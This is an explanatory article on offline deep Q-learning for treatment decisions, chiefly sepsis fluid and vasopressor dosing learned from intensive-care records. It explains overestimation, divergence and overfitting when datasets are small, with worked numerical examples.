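# Offline deep reinforcement learning for treatment decisions: stability and explainability with small datasets

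## What does offline deep reinforcement learning do with treatment records?

Offline deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network on the records of past patients to recommend a treatment at each step of an illness. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions whose result becomes known only later. "Deep" refers to the neural network. "Offline" means the records are fixed, and nobody tries a new treatment on a patient while the network trains. The result is a policy, a rule that gives a treatment for each patient state. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, reviewed 46 studies from 2014 to 2024 and found them concentrated in endocrinology, critical care, oncology and behavioural health. Researchers have developed most of the methods, and most of the criticism, while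 studying one critical care problem, how much fluid and vasopressor to give a patient with sepsis.

### Sepsis and its records

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. Blood vessels widen, blood pressure falls and the organs receive too little oxygen. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow the vessels and raise the pressure. When fluids alone cannot maintain the pressure, the patient is in septic shock, and hospital mortality exceeds 40%, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. The traditional rule was to aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and start vasopressors if the shock persisted. Doctors still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors, and their practice varies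 widely, so the records show similar patients on different doses, which is useful to a learning algorithm.

Studies usually select patients by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which *Sepsis-3 criteria in AmsterdamUMCdb* describes as a suspected or documented infection together with an acute rise of at least two points in the SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score. SOFA rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 (best) to 24 (worst). *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) updated the score for the first time in 30 years, but the best-known sepsis policies are based on the old version.

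Most of the data come from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) contains anonymised records of more than 40,000 patients who stayed in the hospital's critical care units between 2001 and 2012. MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. The records include bedside vital signs at roughly one reading per hour, laboratory results, drugs, procedures, notes and deaths. A successor, MIMIC-IV, covers over 65,000 intensive-care patients from the same hospital.

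### From a chart to a decision process

Before training on such records, researchers rewrite them as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a sequence of decisions made under uncertainty.

The state is the patient's condition at one point in time, written as a list of numbers. Researchers usually divide each sepsis record into four-hour steps and summarise the data in each, for example by averaging the heart rates and adding up the urine volumes. They fill the remaining gaps with estimates. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a critical reassessment of the field, uses 46 variables per step; other teams use 47 or 48. These typically include age, blood pressure, lactate, creatinine and the SOFA score. The record usually starts 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis and ends 48 hours after it, so one patient contributes at most 18 steps.

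The action is the treatment in that step: the total fluid volume and the highest vasopressor dose over the four hours. Each drug has five levels. Level 0 means no drug, and the other four are the quartiles of the non-zero doses in the records. Five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels make 25 possible actions. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used these levels for their system, the AI Clinician:

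| Level | Fluid (mL per 4 hours) | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min, as noradrenaline) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 2 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 3 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 4 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The top fluid level has no upper limit, so one litre and two litres in four hours count as the same treatment. The AI Clinician suggests the median dose of the chosen level.

The reward is a number that scores the result of a step. In the AI Clinician, it is +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive 90 days after admission, −100 if the patient died, and zero at every earlier step. A discount factor, written γ, reduces the value of later rewards. Komorowski and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a survival reward at step 18 is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 84, at step 1.

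A state, the treatment, the reward and the next state form a transition, and all of one patient's transitions in order form a trajectory. The Markov assumption is that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and treatment. For patients, this holds only if the state contains everything that matters from the past. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, point out that several sepsis studies left earlier doses out of the state. Leaving them out assumes that past vasopressors can affect the outcome only through the variables in the state, although these drugs can have serious long-term effects on the heart and blood vessels.

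The records already contain the clinicians' policy, which is the pattern of choices they made. Researchers call this the behaviour policy. The algorithm looks for another policy with a higher expected total reward.

### Predicting the value of a treatment

Deep Q-learning does this using Q-values. The Q-value of a treatment in a given state is the predicted total discounted future reward if the patient receives that treatment now and the policy makes all later decisions. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a Q-value of 60 near the end of the record corresponds to a survival chance of about 80%, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. The policy chooses the treatment with the highest Q-value.

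For the best possible policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state, a the treatment, r the reward, s′ the next state and a′ any treatment available there. E is the average over possible next states. In words, the value of a treatment now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best treatment at the next step.

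A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes in the state and puts out one Q-value per treatment, 25 in the sepsis task. Training adjusts its weights, θ, so that both sides of the Bellman equation agree as closely as possible on the recorded transitions. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average squared gap between the two:

L(θ) = E[ ( y − Q(s, a; θ) )² ], where y = r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

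A second network, called the target network and with weights θ⁻, computes the target y. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes it as a copy of the main network that the algorithm refreshes after a set number of updates and holds fixed in between. Without the copy, every update would also shift the target, and training would become less stable.

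An example with invented numbers shows one update. A patient has low blood pressure and a SOFA score of 9, and the clinicians give fluid level 2 and vasopressor level 1. The main network currently predicts a Q-value of 40 for that choice. The record continues after this step, so the reward is zero. For the patient's next state, the target network's highest output among the 25 treatments is 60. The target is therefore 0 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.4, the error is 19.4 and the squared error is about 376. If the Q-values were stored in a table and the step size were 0.1, the entry would rise from 40 to 41.94. In a network, the update changes shared weights instead, so predictions for other patients and treatments also change.

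The 60 in this example is a prediction. Training a model's prediction towards a target that contains another of its own predictions is called bootstrapping. With this reward, almost every update depends on bootstrapping, because only the last transition of a trajectory has a target based on a real outcome, +100 or −100. Information about the outcome then spreads backwards through the trajectory, roughly one step for each refresh of the target network.

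Sepsis studies commonly add two refinements, the double DQN and the dueling network. In a double DQN, the main network picks the best next treatment and the target network estimates its value. This reduces the upward bias that comes from taking the maximum of uncertain estimates, though *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that it does so only partly. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dueling network, which separately estimates how good the patient's state is and how much better or worse each treatment is than the average treatment in that state, and adds the two. This separation suits patients close to discharge, whose outlook is good on almost any dose.

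### Learning without experiments

The original DQN learned to play video games by trial and error. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the program picks a random action with a small probability, carries it out in a game emulator and stores the result in a memory from which it trains. Trying random vasopressor doses on patients could kill someone. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) give safety and ethics as the reasons medical work relies on historical data. The program then trains on a fixed hospital database instead of a memory it keeps adding to.

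Q-learning can use such data because it is "off-policy", meaning it can learn about one policy from decisions made under another. Its target uses the value of the next treatment that the network rates highest, even if the clinicians chose a different one. Suppose that in the example above they gave no drugs in the following step, and that the network values that choice at 45. A related algorithm called SARSA would use the recorded choice and set the target at 0.99 × 45, or 44.55. Its Q-values would therefore describe the clinicians' policy, whereas the DQN target of 59.4 describes a policy that nobody may ever have followed.

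Predicting an outcome is a different task from choosing a treatment. A mortality model trained on the same database might give a patient a 30% risk of death, but that is the risk under the care such patients usually received, and it does not rank the 25 doses. Another kind of supervised learning predicts what a doctor would do. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* notes that this approach mimics clinicians without regard to how their patients fared. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, preferred reinforcement learning because medicine has no agreed standard for good sepsis dosing. Supervised learning therefore has no correct labels to train on, whereas a reward requires only the outcome. In principle, reinforcement learning can also combine good early decisions from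 one patient's record with good late decisions from another's to find a better sequence than either patient received.

A Q-value is a causal estimate of what would happen if the patient received a given dose. Doctors give more vasopressor to sicker patients, who die more often. If the network's data omit a sign of severity that the doctors could see, the network may attribute deaths caused by the illness to the drug. This problem, called confounding, affects outcome prediction less, because a risk estimate can be accurate without identifying what caused the risk.

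### The AI Clinician and the first deep Q-networks for sepsis

The AI Clinician chose doses using a table of probabilities rather than a neural network. Komorowski and colleagues took 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III, divided them into four-hour steps, and grouped similar steps into 750 states, with two more for death and discharge. They then counted how often each treatment led from one state to another, turned the counts into probabilities, and solved the resulting table for the best policy. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which was an early, simple version of later conservative methods. The team built 500 models from different groupings of the data, kept one, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a separate American database.

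The chosen policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients in the test database received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. Komorowski and colleagues estimated that the policy would outperform the clinicians, but other researchers soon disputed this.

The table-based approach first appeared in a 2016 workshop paper, and Raghu and colleagues built on it a year before the AI Clinician was published. They objected that grouping patients discards physiological detail, since two patients in the same group receive the same recommendation even if their lactate levels differ. They instead fed the 47 variables directly into a dueling double DQN with two hidden layers of 128 units each, and trained it on 80% of 17,898 patients. The reward was +15 for leaving hospital alive and −15 for death. With no other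 rewards, no true Q-value can lie outside that range, but they still found it useful to clip the target network's outputs to ±15 and penalise the main network for exceeding those limits. From the remaining records, they estimated a hospital mortality of 12.8% under the network's policy, compared with 13.9% under the clinicians'. The estimate was 11.2% for a version that first compressed the patient data.

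A reward that arrives only at the end gives the network little to learn from along the way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), Raghu and colleagues therefore added a small reward at each step:

r = −0.025 (if SOFA stays the same and is above zero) − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

Lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so lactate can add or subtract at most 2 points, compared with 15 at the end. If SOFA rises by two points and lactate by one unit, the reward is −0.25 − 1.52, or about −1.77. With this reward, the network used vasopressors as sparingly as the clinicians did in patients with low and medium SOFA scores. Its choices differed from theirs when SOFA scores were above 15. Raghu and colleagues attributed this to the small number of such cases and advised against relying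 on the model for those patients.

### Other treatments, and what counts as small

All of these datasets are small by the standards of deep learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained their networks on 200 million frames of each Atari game. The 17,898 sepsis patients provide at most about 320,000 four-hour steps, and only 2,315 of the patients died. When the reward is based on survival, the number of deaths often limits learning more than the number of steps does.

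Different treatments have different shortages of data. In mechanical ventilation, where a policy might choose the settings or when to take a patient off the machine, records from thousands of patients can come from a single hospital. Of the AI Clinician's 17,083 training admissions, 9,362 involved a ventilator. But unusual settings are scarce in these records, as are rare events such as a patient having to go back on the machine. For insulin dosing, a glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, so a handful of people can fill a large file, but the data still reflect only their bodies and habits. Treatment with cancer drugs involves few decisions per patient, often weeks apart, and the outcome may take years to appear. Patients can also be scarce, since about a fifth of cancers diagnosed in the United States are rare, as Frommeyer and colleagues point out.

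A larger cohort can still yield few new recommendations. Lee and colleagues used data from 36,570 hospitalisations to study a much simpler daily choice, whether to give a diuretic (a drug that removes excess fluid) to patients short of breath. They used a table of 60 states, again with rewards of ±100. In 36 states, the choice made little difference to the predicted outcome, so they left it to clinicians. The policy recommended what most clinicians already did in 22 others and something different in the remaining two.

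## Why can deep Q-learning fail when it cannot collect new data?

The original DQN kept playing Atari games while it trained. If it overestimated the value of a move, it soon made that move, scored less than predicted and lowered the estimate. A DQN trained only on hospital records can't correct its estimates this way, because the records show only what clinicians chose to do. Its Q-values can end up higher than any total reward possible for a patient, and its policy uses those values to choose treatments.

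### How one wrong value spreads

In the previous section's example, the target was 59.4 because the highest prediction for the next state was 60. Suppose that prediction was for a high vasopressor dose without fluids, which no clinician in the records gave to a similar patient, and that its true value is 30. If the best choice in that state is to give no drugs, with a true value of 45, the correct target is 44.55, so the network trains towards a number almost 15 points too high.

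Nothing in the data directly corrects the estimate of 60, because the loss compares predictions with targets only for recorded treatments, and this dose has no record in that state. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) gives this missing feedback as the reason overestimates persist in offline training. The error also spreads to earlier steps. When the algorithm updates the step before, its target contains the inflated value, which discounting barely reduces. An error of 14.85 points is still 13.4 points ten steps earlier, if the path leading to the inflated value has the highest estimated value at every step in between.

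Without new data, deep Q-learning can misestimate the Q-value of a treatment that the records rarely or never show in a given state. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this extrapolation error. The most obvious cause is missing data. In a table, a treatment that nobody received keeps its starting value. In a network, its value depends on weights fitted to other patients and other doses, and it can be far too high or too low. Scarce data cause a similar error. If only two patients received a dose in some state and both recovered by chance, the dose will appear to always work there. The paper also attributes the error to the training loss, which is dominated by common treatments. The network may therefore fit those treatments closely and still be inaccurate for the ones its own policy would choose.

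The experiments used a simulated one-legged robot and DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous movements. In one test, two copies of the algorithm trained for a million steps on identical data, but only the first controlled the robot that generated it. The second copy did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the first stayed stable. Poor data cannot explain the gap, since the first copy learned well from the same data. In another test, the records came from a trained expert. The offline copy soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose value it overestimated, and failed to learn the task.

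Sepsis policies choose from a fixed list of doses, much as an Atari player chooses from a fixed set of buttons. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing offline algorithms on Atari games, using data collected by a single policy. The algorithms performed worse than both that policy and a DQN that could collect new data by playing.

More records of the same kind may not help. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained a simulated running robot on expert data and found that its real scores were negative while its Q-values were enormous and positive. Enlarging the dataset did not close the gap, so ordinary overfitting was not the whole explanation. They describe the build-up of error with an inequality:

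ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · maxₐ′ E[ ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′) ]

Here ζₖ is the total error of a Q-value after k rounds of training, and δₖ is the gap between the prediction and its target in that round. Each round can add a new error to the discounted error from the next state. Training reduces δ only for recorded pairs of state and treatment, so δ can stay large for all other pairs. In a small grid world where the true values were known, Kumar and colleagues found that large errors started in rarely visited states and spread to frequently visited ones. A sepsis state with thousands of records can therefore still get a wrong Q-value if its targets depend on treatments that the records rarely include.

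### Why the maximum is too high

Chance errors push the target up even when every treatment appears in the records. Suppose all 25 treatments have the same true value, and each Q-value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points on the ±100 scale. The target uses only the highest Q-value. The expected maximum of 25 such errors is 1.97 standard deviations, so the highest Q-value is about 9.8 points too high on average. This upward bias is called overestimation.

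After discounting, the target one step earlier is 9.7 points too high. If the Q-values at that step have fresh errors of the same size, the maximum adds another 9.8 points, and the next target back is 0.99 × (9.8 + 9.7), or 19.4 points too high. The bias after k backward steps is:

Bₖ = 0.99 × (9.8 + Bₖ₋₁), with B₀ = 0

The overestimate reaches about 48 points after five steps and about 93 after ten. If a patient has a 60% chance of survival, the true value of their state is roughly 20. After ten steps, the network would predict about 113, although certain survival is worth only 100.

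In practice, the bias is smaller if one treatment is clearly best, because that treatment usually has the highest Q-value despite the errors. Errors that raise or lower all 25 values together add no bias on average. But errors can cause bias even if they are not independent. In their double DQN paper, van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if all m treatments in a state have equal true values, and the errors sum to zero but have a mean square of C, the highest Q-value is too high by at least √(C / (m − 1)). With 25 treatments and errors of typical size 5 (C = 25), that minimum is about 1 point per step.

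A bias that raised every Q-value equally would do no harm because it would not change the ranking of treatments, but extrapolation error makes an equal bias unlikely. Suppose 20 treatments are common and have errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, while five are rare and have errors with a standard deviation of 15. The largest overestimate then averages more than 17 points, and it belongs to a rare treatment about nine times in ten. Taking the maximum therefore tends to select the treatments with the least data, which later affects the recommendations.

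In this example, with errors of constant size, the bias Bₖ cannot exceed about 973 points however many steps the formula covers, and a sepsis record has at most 18 steps. Divergence is a different failure, in which the Q-values keep growing for as long as training continues.

### The deadly triad

Offline deep Q-learning can diverge because it combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation (using one set of weights to produce the values of many states, as a neural network does). Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the "deadly triad".

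*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with two states and a single weight, w. The model predicts a value of w for state 1 and 2w for state 2, which follows it. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. Suppose the algorithm updates w using only state 1. The prediction is w and the target is 2γw, where γ is the discount factor, so each update changes w in proportion to (2γ − 1)w. With a discount factor of 0.99, each update moves the prediction toward the target but moves the target about twice as far in the same direction, so the error grows. If the step size is 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and a predicted value for state 1 that starts at 1 passes 100 after 50 updates.

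Removing any one part of the triad makes this much less likely:

- **Without function approximation,** each state and treatment has its own entry in a table. Raising one entry leaves the others alone, so an update cannot accidentally raise its own target. The bias from the maximum and the guesses for untried treatments remain, but the values stay bounded.
- **Without bootstrapping,** the target is the outcome that the patient actually had, +100 or −100 after discounting. This is ordinary regression towards a fixed number. The difficulty is that the outcome followed from the clinicians' later choices, so it does not directly give the value of a different policy.
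- **Without off-policy data,** the algorithm updates the states and actions it uses as targets about as often as it uses them. In the two-state example, regular updates to state 2 would pull w back to zero. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the values and the policy then improve together and become consistent with each other. SARSA comes close to this on hospital records, because the next recorded treatment in its target is itself a training example, but it values only the clinicians' policy.

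The triad does not always cause divergence, since the original DQN combined all three parts and learned to play many games. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues tested 336 settings of DQN and its variants on 57 Atari games, with three runs of each. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and the discount was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted a run as showing "soft divergence" if any estimate exceeded that limit.

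Plain Q-learning passed the limit in 61% of runs, compared with about 10% for double Q-learning with a target network. Less bootstrapping also helped. When plain Q-learning bootstrapped after every step, 94% of runs passed the limit, compared with 21% when it added up ten steps of real rewards first. Sampling that made the data more off-policy raised the rate from 52% to 77%. Under plain Q-learning, larger networks were slightly less stable than small ones, although they often played better.

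Value estimates did not grow without bound in any run. They often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Some programs with estimates near 1,000 still played reasonably well, which suggests that their estimates still ranked the actions correctly. But programs with unrealistic estimates generally scored worse. All these programs kept collecting new data by playing as they learned, so their recovery is weak evidence about training on fixed records.

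### How an update can raise its own target

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of divergence when training on fixed records. It attributes divergence to a mechanism called self-excitation, which is the two-state problem in a neural network whose weights link thousands of predictions.

In the sepsis example, the prediction was 40, the best next value was 60 and the target was 59.4, which left a gap of 19.4. Suppose one update raises the prediction to 42. Because the predictions share weights, the best next value also changes. If it rises to 61, the new target is 60.39 and the gap shrinks to 18.39. If it rises to 63, the new target is 62.37 and the gap widens to 20.37. The next update is then larger, and the cycle repeats.

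Whether this happens depends on how strongly the network links the two predictions. Yue and colleagues measure the link with the neural tangent kernel:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here x and x′ are two pairs of state and treatment, f is the network's prediction, and ∇f measures how much the prediction changes when each weight changes slightly. A large kernel value means that an update for x also changes the prediction for x′. With a single transition, self-excitation occurs when γ · k(x*, x) exceeds k(x, x), where x* is the next state paired with its highest-valued treatment.

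For a whole dataset, X stands for all the recorded pairs and X* for all the next states with their highest-valued treatments. G is the table of kernel values between two such sets. The condition depends on the matrix

A = γ · G(X*, X) − G(X, X)

Each update multiplies the vector of prediction errors by (I + ηA), where I is the identity matrix and η is the learning rate. Each eigenvector of A is a pattern of errors that the update multiplies by 1 + ηλ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is above zero, its pattern grows with each update and training diverges. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM).

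The formula also explains why each part of the triad matters. Without bootstrapping, the first term disappears, so no eigenvalue can be positive. With nearly on-policy data, X* nearly equals X, so A is close to −(1 − γ) · G(X, X), which also has no positive eigenvalues. When the Q-values are stored in a table, the kernel between different entries is zero, and the discount keeps the eigenvalues negative.

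Yue and colleagues tested the condition on D4RL, a collection of recorded data from simulated robots. They varied the discount factor and counted training as divergent once predicted Q-values exceeded a million. Training diverged where SEEM was positive, and within a run the Q-values rose sharply as SEEM increased. They also used a simpler task in which a point moved on a plane with eight possible actions and all rewards were zero. The theory implied that the inverse of the Q-value should fall in a straight line and reach zero at a predictable step. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 reached zero at step 605, and the network did collapse there. With the more widely used Adam optimiser, Q-values grew more slowly. In a three-layer network, they rose with the cube of the number of steps, as predicted.

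The underlying problem is how common networks behave far from their data. In one illustration, slightly increasing the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) raised the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much, although one would expect the influence to fade with distance. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each hidden layer to a standard mean and spread, largely restores this fading. Yue and colleagues showed that it keeps the kernel bounded however far apart the two points are. Their argument that it also lowers SEEM is informal, but their experiments support it. Dropout and weight decay, two common remedies for overfitting, did not stop the divergence.

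Layer normalisation made the most difference when data were scarce. Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the transitions from nine robot tasks and trained several offline algorithms on them. Adding layer normalisation raised the total score of CQL, a conservative method, from about 50 to 300, but changed it little when CQL was trained on all the data. A total of 300 is still weak, because it averages about 33 points per task, while the best methods average more than 90 on the full datasets. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) also describes layer normalisation as a way to reduce extrapolation error. However, a bounded Q-value can still be wrong, and the estimated value of a dose that nobody gave is still a guess.

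Applying the theory to treatment calls for caution because it assumes that learning steps are very small and that the highest-valued actions and the direction of the kernel settle during training. Yue and colleagues observed this settling in all their tasks but could not explain it. They also left out slowly changing target networks. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) warns more generally that kernel analysis normally rests on assumptions that do not fit how reinforcement learning is usually trained. *AdamO* (2026) has since used a related matrix condition that includes the learning rate, and links value explosion on a robot-hand task to the same kind of threshold.

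None of these tests used patient records, so they give only indirect evidence about sepsis. In the robot tasks, the diverging values occurred at the most extreme movements available. A sepsis network has 25 fixed outputs, so it cannot move towards more extreme doses. However, its outputs share hidden layers and inputs such as lactate can be extremely high, so self-excitation is still a plausible cause of divergence in a sepsis DQN.

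### What target networks and double Q-learning repair

A target network stops an update from immediately moving its own target, which slows self-excitation but does not always prevent it. In the two-state example, if the main weight fully reaches its target before each refresh, every refresh multiplies w by 2 × 0.99, or 1.98, and after ten refreshes w is more than 900 times its starting value. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved that training converges with a modified target network and a penalty on large weights. Their proof covers linear models, and training converges to the solution of the penalised problem. For deep networks, the support is experimental. When Yue and colleagues trained on 10% and 50% of the robot data, adding a slowly changing target network and double Q-learning reduced divergence and raised scores, and layer normalisation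 raised scores further.

Double Q-learning addresses the bias from the maximum by using one set of value estimates to choose the treatment and another to evaluate it. In the 25-treatment example, if the second set had independent errors, its average error for the selected treatment would be zero, and the bias of 9.8 points would disappear. In double DQN, however, the second set comes from the target network, an older copy of the network that chooses the treatment. If the errors of the two networks have a correlation of 0.8, the bias is still 0.8 × 9.8, or about 7.9 points per step, and about 74 points over ten steps instead of 93.

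*Deep Double Q-learning* found that double DQN overestimated action values in 56 of 57 Atari games. Training two sets of Q-values, each using the other for its targets, reduced the overestimation in 42 games. Two fully separate networks reduced it further and often underestimated instead. Giving each network its own half of the data lowered the estimates even more, but the separate networks then played much worse. Only 2,315 of the sepsis patients in MIMIC-III died, so such a split would leave each network with fewer than 1,200 deaths.

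Neither technique provides data on treatments missing from the records. In *DeepEN*, a study of tube feeding in intensive care, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) defined 64 combinations of calories, protein and water, but removed 13 that never occurred in the records of more than 11,000 patients. Many of the remaining 51 were rare in particular states, so they also added a conservative penalty to their dueling double DQN, noting that the network does not itself deal with treatments that have little data. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) likewise called extrapolation error a major drawback of training on health records and chose a method that restricts the policy to likely actions.

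Training a second network from different starting weights does not solve this either. Both networks learn from the same patients, including those who recovered or died by chance. If a sign of severity is missing from the records, it is missing for both. Networks of the same design also tend to fill gaps in the data in similar ways. Two networks can therefore agree on a high value for an untested dose without providing independent evidence for it.

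Researchers have tried to avoid this by training many networks and using a low estimate from the group, assuming their estimates will differ where data are scarce. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) found that one simulated robot task needed as many as 500 networks for stable training. With fewer networks, the predictions changed so similarly near the recorded actions that the penalty for differing estimates was too small.

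When a group of networks all train towards one shared, deliberately low target, the penalty for disagreement between them can raise value estimates instead of lowering them. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) proves that this can happen with very wide networks. In 1,000 simulations with small random datasets and simple linear models, the "pessimistic" estimate was too optimistic in 221. In the paper's analysis, this could not happen when each network computed its own targets. However, those networks still learn from the same records, so an error they all share produces no disagreement and no penalty.

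## What changes when the dataset is small?

The number of transitions makes a clinical dataset look more informative than it is, because each patient has only one final outcome. Suppose a hospital has ten-step records for 500 sepsis patients, 15% of whom died. A network can train on 5,000 transitions, but only 75 deaths. Steps from the same patient also resemble each other. Someone whose kidneys are failing at noon usually still has failing kidneys at four o'clock, so ten steps from one patient provide less information than one step from each of ten patients.

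The shortage is worse for unusual treatments. If clinicians chose a certain dose in 1% of steps, it appears 50 times. Suppose 50 different patients received it, and 85% of such patients survive. The standard error of the estimated survival rate is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 50) ≈ 0.05

For a dose used 50 times, the standard error of the survival rate is about five percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval is roughly 20 points wide. With rewards of ±100, each percentage point of survival changes the Q-value by two points, so the Q-value's standard error is about ten points. If only ten patients account for all 50 uses, the standard error of the survival rate could be as high as 11 percentage points. Reducing it to one percentage point would take 1,275 patients on that dose, more than twice as many as the hospital treated.

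These figures don't account for the patient's state. Dividing the 50 uses among ten levels of severity leaves five per level. If the true survival rate at one level is 85%, there is a 44% chance that all five patients survive and the dose looks perfectly safe. Taking the maximum over treatments favours lucky results like this one. Rewarding changes in SOFA and lactate at every step gives the network more rewards to learn from, but it adds no deaths to the data and helps only to the extent that those changes predict survival.

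### Overfitting in small robot datasets

A network with enough weights can overfit, meaning that it memorises such chance results in its training data and becomes less accurate on new cases. A plain network with 47 inputs, two layers of 128 units and 25 outputs has about 26,000 weights, or roughly 345 for every death in the example.

In *Sparse-Reg*, Arnob, Fujimoto and Precup (2025) tested how offline algorithms perform with little data. They used three simulated robots from D4RL and trained on 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 samples of expert behaviour, whereas common benchmarks use a million or more. They trained for a million updates per run, repeated each run with five random seeds, and scored the final policies in the simulator.

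TD3+BC, AWAC and IQL all have safeguards against extrapolation error, which is misjudging the value of actions missing from the data. The algorithms still failed on the smallest datasets. With 10,000 samples from HalfCheetah, a running-robot task, their average scores were 199, −485 and 218 respectively, while IQL can score above 10,000 on this task with 100,000 samples. Preventing extrapolation error is therefore not enough when data are this scarce.

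Arnob and colleagues' remedy is to switch off most of the network. They score each weight θ by |θ · ∂L/∂θ|, which approximates how much the loss L would change without it. They keep the highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero, and they repeat the selection every 5,000 updates during the first 200,000. With 95% of the weights removed, the scores on 10,000 samples rose to 8,735 for AWAC and 8,522 for IQL, but only to 1,038 for TD3+BC. Gains on the hopping robot were smaller. The best proportion to remove depended on the amount of data, as these average IQL scores on HalfCheetah show:

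| Training samples | 20% removed | 75% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −183 | −323 | 2,454 | 109 |
| 10,000 | −280 | 92 | 8,522 | 290 |
| 50,000 | 6,686 | 10,645 | 9,939 | 52 |
| 100,000 | 10,728 | 11,117 | 10,574 | 544 |

With 10,000 samples, removing 95% of the weights gave a score of 8,522, while removing 75% gave 92. Arnob and colleagues could find the better setting by running both policies in the simulator. A hospital cannot compare policies this way and could choose one that has learned almost nothing. Building a smaller network was not a reliable substitute for removing weights. With 5,000 samples, reducing the hidden layers from 256 units to 64 raised IQL's score from 20 to 181 on HalfCheetah but lowered it from 896 to 741 on the hopping robot.

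The most direct evidence of overfitting comes from behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to imitate the recorded actions. Arnob and colleagues trained such networks on 50,000 samples and measured their errors on another 200,000. The ordinary network's error kept falling on the training samples but rose on the held-out ones. The sparse network fitted the training data less closely but made the smallest errors on the held-out samples. In further tests, the rise in held-out error was clearest with 5,000 and 10,000 samples. A Q-network is harder to check because its targets contain its own predictions, so a small held-out loss shows only that the predictions agree with targets that may be wrong.

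The danger of having too many free weights for the amount of data should also apply to patient data. The scores and the best sparsity levels probably won't, because a robot receives a reward at every step, so its 5,000 steps contain 5,000 rewards, compared with 500 final outcomes in the hospital example. The robot's state also describes its body completely, and its data came from one consistent expert, whereas hospital records omit things that doctors saw and mix the habits of many doctors. Scores also depend on which policy generated the data. With 5,000 samples from a mediocre policy instead of an expert, IQL scored 3,699 on HalfCheetah without any pruning.

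### Why longer treatment sequences can need far more data

A better-sized network can reduce overfitting, but no algorithm can solve some offline problems without an enormous dataset. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved this under the favorable assumptions that the Q-values of every policy are exact weighted sums of d known features and that the data cover all the features as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions, a modest dataset is enough for a single decision, because estimating the weights is ordinary regression. For H decisions in a row, they constructed a problem in which any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples to estimate the value of a policy. The same limit applies to finding a near-optimal policy.

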